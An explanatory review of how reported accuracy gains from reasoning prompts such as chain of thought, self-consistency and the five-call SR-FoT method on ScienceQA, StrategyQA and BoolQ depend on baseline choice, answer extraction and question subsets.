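# Reported gains from reasoning prompts on ScienceQA, StrategyQA and BoolQ: how far the comparisons are meaningful

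## The benchmarks, the prompts and one published comparison

A reasoning prompt is an instruction, or a few worked examples, that leads a language model to write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers have proposed many such prompts since 2022. *Framework of Thoughts* (2026), a paper on software for running these methods, reviews plain step-by-step prompts, methods that break a problem into subproblems, and methods that build a tree of questions and subquestions.

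The evidence for a new method is usually a table of accuracies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Researchers test the same language model on the same questions with the new method and with an older one, and count how many answers match the key each time. The gain is the new method's accuracy minus the older one's, in percentage points ("points" from here on). If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with the older prompt and 83 with the new one, the gain is 3 points. Papers often write this as "3%", which could also mean 3% of 80, or 2.4 points.

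A gain is measured between two methods, so a new method can have a large gain over one rival and almost none over another. The gain is also specific to the underlying model, meaning the language model that receives the prompts. Many papers call this the "base model", a term that can also mean a model that has not been trained to follow instructions.

Gains from reasoning prompts on multiple-choice and yes/no questions are mostly a few points. The running example here is a comparison that covers three benchmarks of this kind, ScienceQA, StrategyQA and BoolQ.

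### The three benchmarks

ScienceQA consists of 21,208 multiple-choice questions that Lu, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Learn to Explain*, took from elementary and high school science curricula. One question asks what bleaching clothes and a piece of apple turning brown have in common. The options are that both are only physical changes, that cooling causes both, that both are chemical changes (the correct answer), and that heating causes both. The number of options varies between questions. The questions cover natural science, social science and what the makers call language science, which includes questions about rhyme.

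Of the questions, 48.7% come with an image and 48.2% with a text context, which may be a full description of a situation or just a hint. Almost a third have both, and a third have neither. Some wordings repeat, so the 21,208 items contain 9,122 different questions. Most items also include a short lecture on the general topic and an explanation of the correct answer, which Lu and colleagues added so that models could learn to explain their answers. They split the items at random into 12,726 for training, 4,241 for validation (tuning a system before its final test) and 4,241 for testing.

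StrategyQA is a smaller set of yes-or-no questions, introduced by Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* and designed to need several steps of reasoning without spelling those steps out. The question in the title is typical. To answer it, one has to realise that it depends on when Aristotle lived and when the laptop appeared, although the wording doesn't mention dates. Another question asks whether a microwave can melt a Toyota Prius battery, which takes four steps: finding the type of battery, the material in it and the melting point of that material, then checking whether a microwave gets that hot.

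Crowd workers wrote the StrategyQA questions, each working from a Wikipedia term and a required answer. Geva and colleagues tested every draft question on several trained models and discarded more than half because the models answered them too easily. The remaining 2,780 questions average fewer than ten words. Each comes with a list of reasoning steps and Wikipedia paragraphs that support them, though researchers can show a model the question alone. The training set has 2,290 questions and the test set has 490. Prompting does not train the model, so researchers can use either set to evaluate a prompting method.

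The questions in BoolQ (short for Boolean Questions) come from people who wanted to know the answer. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) selected Google search queries that looked like yes/no questions, mostly by their first word ("is", "did", "can" and so on). An annotator then looked for a Wikipedia passage that answered the question, and marked the answer as yes or no. One query is "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" Its passage describes the Great Storm of 1987, a violent cyclone that caused casualties in England, France and the Channel Islands, and the marked answer is yes.

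The model gets a passage along with each question, so BoolQ tests reading more than memory. The passages average 108 tokens (words or pieces of words). By Clark and colleagues' classification, the passage directly asserts or denies what is asked in only 38.7% of cases, and the rest take some inference. One question, for example, is whether the television series *Designated Survivor* was shot in the White House, and the passage gives only Toronto as the filming location. BoolQ has about 16,000 questions: 9,400 for training, 3,200 for testing and 3,200 for development, the set on which researchers usually tune and compare systems.

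### From a direct answer to a vote

The simplest way to use a language model on such questions is to have it answer straight away. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call this standard prompting. The prompt contains a few example questions, each followed by only its answer, and then the question for the model to answer. Newer models follow instructions, so researchers can also just ask them to answer immediately. In *Post-Reasoning* (2026), the prompt for the direct condition ends with "State the final answer immediately."

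A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt adds a few sentences of reasoning between the question and answer in each example, and the model continues in the same style. Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After examples without reasoning, the model answered 27. After examples with reasoning, it wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3, and that 3 plus 6 is 9. One of their examples for StrategyQA is whether a pear would sink in water. The reasoning is that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, less than that of water, so it would float and the answer is no. Later researchers found that a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" has a similar effect without examples.

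To find out why reasoning prompts help, Wei and colleagues tried variants on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, with two large models of the time. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem called for, then answered. This gave it extra text to produce but no reasoning. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. In both cases accuracy was about the same as with a direct answer. On those problems, at least, the benefit seems to depend on the model writing actual steps before it answers. The benefit also grew with the difficulty of the problem, and on single-step arithmetic the gains were very small or negative.

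The term "chain-of-thought" has not always meant reasoning before answering. When Lu and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on ScienceQA with GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, they had the model answer first and then write the lecture and explanation. Accuracy was 75.17%, against 73.97% when the model gave only the answer with the same number of examples, a gain of 1.2 points. In a trial on 1,000 questions, they put the lecture and explanation first, and accuracy fell from 73.6% to 55.4%. They attributed the drop mainly to long outputs that stopped, or hit the length limit, before reaching an answer. Below, "chain-of-thought prompt" means one that has the model reason before it answers.

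A language model picks each token from candidates with different probabilities, and users can adjust how random the choice is, usually by setting the temperature. Low temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and higher ones give less probable tokens a greater chance. Spring's *DeepSeek Chat*, a manual for programmers, gives 0.2 as an example of a focused setting and 0.8 as a more random one. A second control, top_p, restricts the choice to the most probable tokens. At 0.1, the model picks only from those that make up the top 10% of the probability.

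Self-consistency makes use of this randomness. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) put the same question to the model many times with a chain-of-thought prompt and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning in each reply. If ten chains on the pear question end in seven noes and three yeses, the method answers no, however good the reasoning in the three chains that ended in yes. The idea is that several sound lines of reasoning often lead to the right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and averaged their results over ten runs of the procedure.

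Complexity-based voting, which appears in tables as C-CoT, takes the majority answer from only the longest reasoning chains. In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) sampled N chains and counted the answers from the K chains with the most reasoning steps, treating each line of text as one step. They favoured longer chains to counter the shortcuts that earlier work by other researchers had shown models sometimes take when they reason. With N at 50, the best K was typically between 30 and 40. When K equals N, the method is ordinary self-consistency. The paper also recommends filling the prompt with long worked examples, a separate idea that other researchers do not always adopt along with the voting method.

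Direct answering and a plain chain of thought count as single-round sampling, because the procedure runs once per question and produces one final answer. Self-consistency and C-CoT are multi-round, because the whole procedure runs several times and the final answer is chosen by vote. A method that takes several model calls, such as SR-FoT, is still single-round if the calls lead to one answer.

### SR-FoT: a syllogism in five calls

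Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SR-FoT* (Syllogistic-Reasoning Framework of Thought) that the conclusion of a chain of thought often does not follow from the steps before it. They propose syllogisms as a remedy. In a syllogism, a major premise gives a general rule (all human beings will die), a minor premise places a particular case under the rule (Socrates is a human being), and the conclusion follows (Socrates will die). If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well.

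A benchmark question does not come with premises, so the model has to supply them. SR-FoT has the model do this over five successive calls, each with its own instructions and worked examples. Wan and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the ScienceQA question "Which word does not rhyme?", for which the options are *bib*, *job* and *sob*.

1. Explain the question. The model receives the question and its context, which for a multiple-choice item includes the options. The instructions tell it to explain what the question means and what information would answer it, and not to answer yet. Here it wrote that one has to understand what rhyming words are and compare the sounds of the three.
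2. State a major premise. The model receives the question, the context and the explanation from the first call. It wrote that words rhyme if they end in similar sounds, and that this usually concerns both the vowel and the consonants of the last syllable.
3. Pose the minor-premise question. The model now sees the question, the context and the major premise, but no longer the explanation. It has to ask for the fact that would connect the rule to the case, and it asked which word has a different ending sound from the others.
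4. Answer that question. The model receives only the new question and the context, with an instruction to think step by step. It answered that *bib* has the different ending.
5. Conclude. The model receives the original question and the two premises. It concluded that *bib* does not rhyme with *job* and *sob*, which is correct.

With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model answered *job*. It wrote that *bib* and *sob* rhyme because both end in the sound "b", then that *job* ends in a different sound, which it also gave as "b". Wan and colleagues conclude that the model had misunderstood what rhyme requires. The major premise in SR-FoT included the vowel, which distinguishes *bib* from the other two.

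Wan and colleagues deliberately give each call only the information its stage needs. They argue that long reasoning lets errors pile up and that surplus information distracts the model. They tested this on StrategyQA with DeepSeek-V2. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 92.7% when the fourth call could also see the original question, and from 93.2% to 92.4% when the third call could not see the context.

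They also removed parts of the procedure on ScienceQA, again with DeepSeek-V2. The full method scored 91.8%. It scored 90.4% without the explanation, 90.9% without the major premise, and 89.4% when the model had to state the minor premise without first posing a question. Two further variants, one without a minor premise and one with everything in a single call, scored 87.7% and 89.8%, but these two figures are swapped between one table and the next. The breakdown by school subject fits 87.7% for the variant without a minor premise.

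SR-FoT needs no training and works with any model that follows instructions. It uses five calls per answer, so it takes more compute than a single-call prompt. Wan and colleagues aim to steer the model towards a valid syllogism but do not promise that the result is always one. A voting version, SC-SR-FoT, runs all five calls several times and takes the majority final answer, as self-consistency (SC-CoT in the paper) does with chains of thought.

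### The settings and the 54 accuracies

Wan and colleagues compared six methods on the three benchmarks. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V2 (236 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5-32B-Chat (32 billion). They call the direct answer "Base".

The published comparison used the 2,224 ScienceQA test questions whose only context is text, the 2,290 StrategyQA training questions, and the 3,270 questions in the BoolQ development set. Other papers use other parts of these benchmarks, so accuracies reported for the same benchmark do not always refer to the same questions. Every prompt contained worked examples, five for ScienceQA and two each for StrategyQA and BoolQ.

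Wan and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2 and top_p to 0.3 for the single-round methods (Base, CoT and SR-FoT). For the multi-round methods (SC-CoT, C-CoT and SC-SR-FoT), they raised these to 0.9 and 0.7 to get more varied samples, and drew ten samples per question. DeepSeek-V2 instead ran at the recommended default temperature of 1 in every condition. Ten samples is far fewer than the 40 and 50 used in the papers that introduced the two voting methods. Wan and colleagues do not give K, the number of chains that voted in C-CoT, in the main text.

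These are all the accuracies in their main results table, in percent.

| Underlying model | Method | Samples per question | ScienceQA | StrategyQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Base | 1 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 79.4 |
| | CoT | 1 | 86.9 | 91.3 | 79.4 |
| | SR-FoT | 1 | 87.4 | 92.1 | 81.7 |
| | SC-CoT | 10 | 87.4 | 91.5 | 82.8 |
| | C-CoT | 10 | 87.4 | 90.2 | 81.0 |
| | SC-SR-FoT | 10 | 88.9 | 93.4 | 85.0 |
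| DeepSeek-V2 | Base | 1 | 87.0 | 92.3 | 86.3 |
| | CoT | 1 | 88.6 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| | SR-FoT | 1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 87.3 |
| | SC-CoT | 10 | 88.6 | 92.4 | 87.4 |
| | C-CoT | 10 | 88.5 | 92.3 | 87.4 |
| | SC-SR-FoT | 10 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 89.4 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | Base | 1 | 87.4 | 90.8 | 83.4 |
| | CoT | 1 | 87.1 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| | SR-FoT | 1 | 88.7 | 91.9 | 84.6 |
| | SC-CoT | 10 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 84.3 |
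| | C-CoT | 10 | 87.2 | 92.0 | 83.9 |
| | SC-SR-FoT | 10 | 90.4 | 94.4 | 88.2 |

In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, SR-FoT has the highest accuracy of the single-round methods and SC-SR-FoT has the highest accuracy of all six methods. SR-FoT scores between 0.5 points (GPT-3.5-turbo on ScienceQA) and 3.2 points (DeepSeek-V2 on ScienceQA) above CoT, with an average gain of 1.5. The gains are larger when both methods use voting, with SC-SR-FoT scoring between 1.5 and 4.4 points above SC-CoT, or 2.6 on average.

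The largest single-round gain in the table is on StrategyQA with GPT-3.5-turbo, where SR-FoT scores 7.3 points above Base but only 0.8 points above CoT. On 2,290 questions, those gains come to about 167 and 18 more correct answers. CoT beats Base in four of the nine combinations, ties in one and scores slightly lower in four, all with DeepSeek-V2 or Qwen.

Each accuracy is a single number. The main text has no error bars, and Wan and colleagues report no repeated runs there.

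The SR-FoT paper concludes that its results demonstrate the method's effectiveness, since SR-FoT scored highest on every benchmark with every model. It attributes the weak results of CoT with DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen to direct answers that were already good, so that the benefit of a chain of thought showed signs of saturation. SR-FoT still brought further gains with these models, which the paper attributes to more rigorous reasoning.

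The SR-FoT paper provides some separate evidence for that explanation. The researchers drew 50 GPT-3.5-turbo cases at random from each benchmark and judged by hand whether every step was correct and followed from the one before. On ScienceQA, 41 of the SR-FoT answers passed, against 38 with CoT. The counts were 46 and 44 on StrategyQA, and 48 and 40 on BoolQ. The researchers also examined 50 wrong SR-FoT answers per benchmark to find where the reasoning failed. On ScienceQA, 24 of the errors came from a faulty minor premise. On StrategyQA, most came from the final reasoning (16) or the major premise (15).

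The underlying models are now old, and they were not new even when Wan and colleagues published the paper in April 2025, in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual AI conference. DeepSeek-V2 dates from May 2024, and DeepSeek (2024) moved its service to a successor, V2.5, that September. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, on which DeepSeek-V2 scores 121, according to the entry *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)*, and the best model scores 173. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo scores 106 and the January 2024 version 116, according to the entries *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jun 2023)* and *GPT-3.5 Turbo (Jan 2024)*; Wan and colleagues do not specify which version they used. OpenAI directs developers to its GPT-6.2 models in its *Changelog* for November 2026, and has scheduled the shutdown of GPT-5 for December 11, 2026.

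We can still learn about the methods from a table like this one, because every method ran on the same three models. SR-FoT beats chain of thought by 0.8 points in one comparison and 3.2 in another, and it beats direct answering by 0.9 to 7.3 points. Which of these differences come from better reasoning rather than some other cause?

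## What the gain is measured against: the direct answer

A gain grows as much when the baseline does worse as when the new method does better. The simplest baseline is the direct answer, but a model has no fixed accuracy when answering directly. Researchers have to choose the prompt, how much the model may write, and how to find the answer in its reply, and each choice can change the gain.

StrategyQA is an early and extreme case. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, introduced the phrase "Let's think step by step" and tested it on 2,290 StrategyQA questions with a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. When the model answered directly, its accuracy was 12.7% if the prompt ended with "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% if it ended with "The answer is". With chain of thought and matching cues after the reasoning, accuracy was 54.8%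 and 52.3% respectively. Reasoning therefore raised accuracy by 42.1 points with the first pair of cues and lowered it by 2.0 points with the second.

Random guessing gets about half of all yes/no questions right, so an accuracy of 12.7% can't reflect what the model knew. The scoring program took the first "yes" or "no" in each reply, and most replies to the first cue probably contained neither. If the replies that did contain one were right as often as those to the second cue, about three-quarters of the replies to the first cue had no answer the program could score. Kojima and colleagues reported that step-by-step prompting brought no gain on commonsense questions, the category in which they placed StrategyQA, and they did not present the 42 points as a success. The lowest direct-answer accuracy in the SR-FoT table is 79.4%, so no failure on this scale happened there.

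### Asking for a direct answer and forcing one

A direct answer can also have the opposite problem of including reasoning it should leave out. Many current models write out their working whether or not the prompt asks for it. Researchers can get a direct answer from such a model in two ways. In a requested baseline, they ask for the answer alone without restricting the model's output. In a forced baseline, they write the opening of the answer into the model's reply, let the model continue, and stop it after a few words.

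Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that only four of the 20 published comparisons they examined restricted what the model could write in its direct answer. They then measured how much this matters, using 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of logic and language tasks). They held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages), until the end to test their findings.

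Each model answered every question under three conditions. In the first, the prompt told it to think step by step, and in the second, the prompt asked for only the final answer. Both prompts asked for the answer inside a box command, which frames a result in typeset mathematics. The third, forced condition used the second prompt, but the researchers wrote the start of the box command for the model, which could then add at most 16 tokens (64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names). They repeated all three conditions with 24 prompt templates that differed in wording and layout, and averaged the gains.

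One MATH-500 question asks what to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, a Qwen model still explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and it correctly answered 3/2 after 84 tokens. When the researchers started the answer box for it, so that it had to answer immediately, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong. With chain of thought, it used 218 tokens and was right again. On this question, chain of thought therefore shows a gain only when compared with the forced answer.

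Ariel and colleagues counted a requested reply as long if it exceeded 16 tokens, and called the share of long replies *w*. The average *w* was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. It varied widely between models, from 0% to 100% on GSM8K.

A long reply doesn't always contain reasoning. The researchers used a language model to mark which of 2,525 requested replies contained at least one step towards the answer that the question did not already state. Such a step appeared in 63% of the long replies on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones. Most of the other long replies only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Two people who labelled a sample agreed with the model's labels about as often as with each other's.

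The extra writing raised accuracy. On MATH-500 questions where the requested reply was long, it was correct 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers. Where the requested reply was short, it did about as well as a forced answer (24.3% against 27.9%).

The study also included Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, again with its reasoning mode off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, it replied at length 79% of the time. Its gain from chain of thought was 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) against the requested baseline and 16.0 points (12.5 to 19.5) against the forced one, a difference too large for chance error to explain. The table gives its results on a smaller set of 100 questions per benchmark. Accuracies and shares are in percent, and gains are in points, calculated from unrounded accuracies.

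| Benchmark | Long requested replies | Requested | Forced | Chain of thought | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 96.3 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 76 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| HotpotQA | 1 (over 64 tokens) | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

### Correcting for the reasoning in the baseline

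The share of long replies, *w*, gives a rough conversion from the gain over the forced baseline to the gain over the requested baseline. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought and F its forced accuracy. If long requested replies are as accurate as chain of thought, and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, then requested accuracy is *w*C + (1 − *w*)F. The gain over the requested baseline is therefore (1 − *w*)(C − F), which is the gain over the forced baseline multiplied by 1 − *w*.

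For Qwen4-Max on the 398 questions, 1 − *w* is 0.21, which multiplied by 16.0 gives 3.4 points. The measured gain over the requested baseline was 2.7 points, so the long replies account for nearly all of the difference between the two baselines.

The choice of baseline also affects which models seem to benefit most from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more from chain of thought under each of two baselines. Switching baselines reversed the order for 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of these pairs had nearly equal gains, but on MATH-500 the order also reversed for 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines. Changing the prompt template while keeping the baseline reversed the order for only 4% to 8% of pairs.

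Multiplying by 1 − *w* removed many of the reversals. On MATH-500, the forced-baseline and requested-baseline gains ordered 84 of 406 pairs differently before the correction and 24 after it. On GSM8K, the number fell from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only when the researchers also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. It did not help on HotpotQA, because a long reply there is often just a long name. Only a fifth of the replies over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step.

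The requested baseline is also sensitive to wording. When the GSM8K prompt didn't mention working, every model always replied at length, and switching to the forced baseline reversed half of the pairs. When the prompt included an instruction not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models still replied at length a third of the time, and the switch reversed 16% of pairs. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% under all six wordings the researchers tried.

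Examples in the prompt can also change how much a model writes. When the prompt included five solved questions that showed only the answers, *w* on GSM8K fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points when the researchers requested the answer, but rose by 2.9 points when they forced it. This is probably because the examples helped the models to answer but also stopped them from reasoning, which lowers accuracy only where the model was otherwise free to reason.

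Ariel and colleagues write that "neither baseline is correct for every purpose." If a company would otherwise ask a model for the final answer, the gain over that request shows what chain of thought would add, since the company already benefits from any reasoning in those replies. The forced baseline comes closer to measuring what written reasoning contributes, but it also interferes with the model in other ways. When asked for the final answer on MATH-500, one Qwen model wrote working in only 4% of its replies, yet it scored 36.2% this way and 50.7% when the researchers began its reply.

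Using the wrong baseline can lead to a worse choice of models for chain of thought. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can use chain of thought on only a third of its models and chooses those with the largest gains. If the team chose by forced-baseline gains but then ran its models with a request for the answer, the average gain per chosen model was 13.1 points lower on MATH-500 than if it had chosen by requested-baseline gains, and 3.0 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard.

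### Yes/no and multiple-choice questions

Most of these large effects come from mathematics, where working through a problem helps a lot. Ariel and colleagues did not test ScienceQA, StrategyQA or BoolQ. The closest of their four benchmarks is HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts, like those of StrategyQA, and come with passages, like those of BoolQ. However, they left out its yes/no questions. On the rest, the median gain from chain of thought across models was only 0.7 points over the forced baseline and 1.6 over the requested one. Changing the baseline still reversed the order of 21% of model pairs, because when all the gains are small, small shifts can reorder the models.

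Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested BoolQ and StrategyQA, along with two multiple-choice benchmarks of exam questions from many subjects (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two benchmarks of open-ended mathematics problems. Their six models included GPT-5.4, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They first turned the built-in reasoning mode off, or to its lowest setting, and gave no instruction about reasoning. Then they added a strict request to give the final answer without reasoning. With four of the models, they also started the reply with "The answer is" and an open box.

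A language model classified each reply by whether it contained an explicit inference, and its labels matched those of human readers on 98.8% of a sample. In the table, the shares of replies with reasoning cover all six models, and the accuracies cover the four that the researchers tested in all three ways. All figures are percentages.

| Answer type | Replies with reasoning, mode off | Replies with reasoning, strict request | Accuracy, mode off | Accuracy, strict request | Accuracy, reply started for the model |
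|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.2 | 0.1 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Open-ended | 99.7 | 62.0 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 |

On the yes/no questions, models rarely reasoned even without the strict request. Adding it removed nearly all the remaining reasoning, and accuracy stayed the same. Starting the reply for the model then lowered accuracy by 9 points, although there was almost no written reasoning left to remove, so the loss must come from the procedure itself. Lei and colleagues did not cut the replies short, but they scored only the first box, even if the model corrected itself afterwards, and some models left that box empty or never closed it. A forced baseline on BoolQ and StrategyQA could therefore make chain of thought look several points better through effects unrelated to reasoning, so a strict request seems the fairer comparison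 there.

On multiple-choice questions, however, nearly half of the replies contained reasoning when the models had no instruction against it. The strict request for a direct answer removed most of this reasoning, and accuracy fell by 5 points. A loosely worded request could therefore hide a real gain of several points on these questions.

How often a model reasons before answering also depends on the subject. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B reasoned in 4% of its replies to humanities questions in MMLU and 60% of its replies to questions in science, technology and mathematics. ScienceQA also mixes subjects, so the amount of reasoning in a baseline that asks for a direct answer may vary across the benchmark.

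The answer format also affects how much models write. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numeric answers as yes/no questions about whether a proposed answer was correct. A Qwen3 model reasoned in 87% of its replies to the original questions and 37% of its replies to the yes/no versions. Its accuracy was almost the same on both (77.8% and 78.9%).

Researchers can check for this problem without forcing the model to answer immediately. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared chain of thought with direct answers on 20 datasets and 14 models. They recorded where the answer appeared in each reply to make sure it came early in the direct condition. They still found little or no difference on commonsense and reading-comprehension questions.

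Sprague and colleagues also collected 1,218 published comparisons from 110 papers. Outside mathematics, symbolic tasks and logic, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. ScienceQA was one of the exceptions with a large gain, which they call hard to interpret without a breakdown by subject or question type. Some of the direct answers in those papers probably contained reasoning, which would make the published gains too small. But their own experiments, in which they checked where the answer appeared, gave similar results.

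In the SR-FoT table, a poor direct answer (the "Base" column) can't affect the comparison between two other methods. If SR-FoT scores 91.8% and chain of thought 88.6% with the same model, SR-FoT is still 3.2 points ahead. The choice of baseline does matter for the gains over Base, and for claims about which of the three models benefits most from reasoning.

Wan and colleagues attribute the small chain-of-thought gains of DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen to direct answers that were already good. Those answers may have been good because they contained reasoning, but we can't tell from the table, which doesn't give the length of the replies. This explanation seems unlikely on StrategyQA and BoolQ, since the newer models that Lei and colleagues tested seldom reasoned on yes/no questions. It is more plausible on ScienceQA, but if the worked examples in the Base prompts showed only answers, that counts against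 it there too.

### Reasoning before or after the answer

In the original ScienceQA experiments, GPT-3's accuracy was 1.2 points higher with chain-of-thought prompting (75.17%, up from 73.97%). But GPT-3 gave its answer before writing the lecture and explanation, and a language model writes from left to right, so the lecture and explanation can't have helped it produce the answer.

Any real effect must instead come from the prompt, where the two worked examples now included lectures and explanations. These additions may have helped the model a little. But the examples generally made little difference, since Lu and colleagues measured 74.04% accuracy without any. When the examples included explanations but no lectures, accuracy was 74.61%, a gain of 0.6 points. We can't tell from any of these figures whether GPT-3 answered science questions better after reasoning about them.

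In the trial on 1,000 questions, Lu and colleagues tested four versions that put the reasoning before the answer, and all four did much worse than answering first.

| What the model wrote, in order | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer, lecture, explanation | 73.6 |
| Lecture, answer | 60.6 |
| Explanation, answer | 56.0 |
| Lecture, explanation, answer | 55.4 |
| Explanation, lecture, answer | 51.5 |

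The fall from 73.6% to 55.4% doesn't show that reasoning harms accuracy on ScienceQA, because the unfinished replies that Lu and colleagues blamed for most of it could well explain all of it. If the finished replies were as accurate as before and the unfinished ones scored nothing, about one reply in four would have to be unfinished to produce that fall. But Lu and colleagues scored replies by choosing the option most similar to the model's output, so an unfinished reply may have been marked correct by luck. If unfinished replies did as well as random guessing, which gets about 40% on ScienceQA, about one reply in two would have to be unfinished.

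The length limit probably does not fully account for the figures. Lectures average 125 words and explanations 48, so the model should have reached the limit more often when it wrote a lecture before the answer than when it wrote an explanation, but accuracy was higher with the lecture. Replies that stopped after the explanation without giving an answer would fit the figures better.

Wei and colleagues found that on GSM8K, writing the reasoning after the answer did no better than answering directly, which is consistent with the small gain from answering first. Interpreting a chain-of-thought column therefore requires knowing whether the answer came before or after the reasoning, and how many replies reached an answer.

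### Finding the answer in the reply

A program has to extract the answer from each reply before the reply can be scored. A direct answer may be a single letter, but a chain of thought can include several options before the final answer, so the extraction rule can affect scores differently in the two conditions.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of answer extraction. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters answered the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, and the researchers scored the same saved replies with three rules. Taking the last number in the reply as the answer gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

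GSM8K answers are numbers, but multiple-choice questions have the same problem. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied five rules for extracting answers to the replies of five reasoning models on MMLU. The models sometimes gave the text of an option instead of its letter, or wrote the letter in a format that a rule did not recognise. In one reply, a rule that looked for the last single capital letter picked up the C in a unit of measurement. The choice of rule also affected which model looked best. Of three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the smallest came first under two of the rules and the middle one under two others.

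How to score a reply with no readable answer is partly a matter of judgement. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), a paper on how the mix of questions in a benchmark affects its results, counts such replies as wrong because a model should be able to follow the answer format. For one small Gemma model, the program found no answer in 98% of the Korean replies and 13% of the English ones. The resulting score fairly describes how often the model gives a usable reply, but it is a poor measure of how often the model knows the answer.

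The choice of scoring method can hide a gain when prompts are compared. Ariel and colleagues scored their replies in two ways. Strict scoring accepted only correct answers in the required format, while content scoring also accepted correct answers in other formats. Human readers checked a sample of the answers that only content scoring had accepted and confirmed 98% of them. On BIG-Bench Hard, many models reasoned to the right answer but gave it in the wrong format, so the median gain from chain of thought over the requested baseline was 11.8 points with strict scoring and 20.5 with content scoring.

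Format rules can also create a gain. Putting five solved examples before the request raised strict accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard by 21.7 points, but content accuracy by only 1.4. The examples had mostly taught the models how to format the answer, and the share of replies in the required format rose from 56% to 99%.

This can happen even where reasoning adds almost nothing, as it did with a larger Qwen model of about 125 billion parameters. When asked for only the answer to a HotpotQA question, the model usually gave it without a box. With strict scoring, its requested accuracy was 18.8% and its gain from chain of thought was 42.8 points. With content scoring, its requested accuracy was 61.3% and the gain was 2.9 points, so about 40 of the 43 points came from the missing box.

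Jo and colleagues propose asking the model again instead of using extraction rules. Their method shows the model the question and its earlier reply, followed by the word "Answer:", and takes the short answer it gives. This raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 5.0 points over the best of the five rules for each model, and put the largest Qwen3 model first. The researchers also read 300 replies on which the rule and the new answer disagreed, and found that the new answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning much more often. Some of the improvement may still come from the model changing its answer on the second call.

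A multi-stage prompt can have the same advantage unintentionally. In SR-FoT's last call, the model is asked only for a conclusion, so the final reply may be short and easy to score, whereas a chain-of-thought reply contains both the reasoning and the answer. SR-FoT's average gain over chain of thought is 1.5 points, which is within the range that Jo and colleagues obtained just by asking again. The effect is likely to be smaller for SR-FoT, though, because the models Jo and colleagues tested wrote much longer replies, and the worked examples in the SR-FoT comparison probably kept the answers in a regular format. Measuring the effect would require the share of replies with no readable answer under each method.

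## Which questions are scored, and with what supporting text

Two research teams can both report accuracy on ScienceQA but score different questions. One may use the whole test set, and another only the questions without pictures. The amount of supporting text in the prompt also varies, from none to a passage that nearly gives the answer. Within one table, such as the SR-FoT comparison, every method normally gets the same questions, so these choices don't obviously favour any method, but they do affect how large the gains are and whether gains from two papers are comparable.

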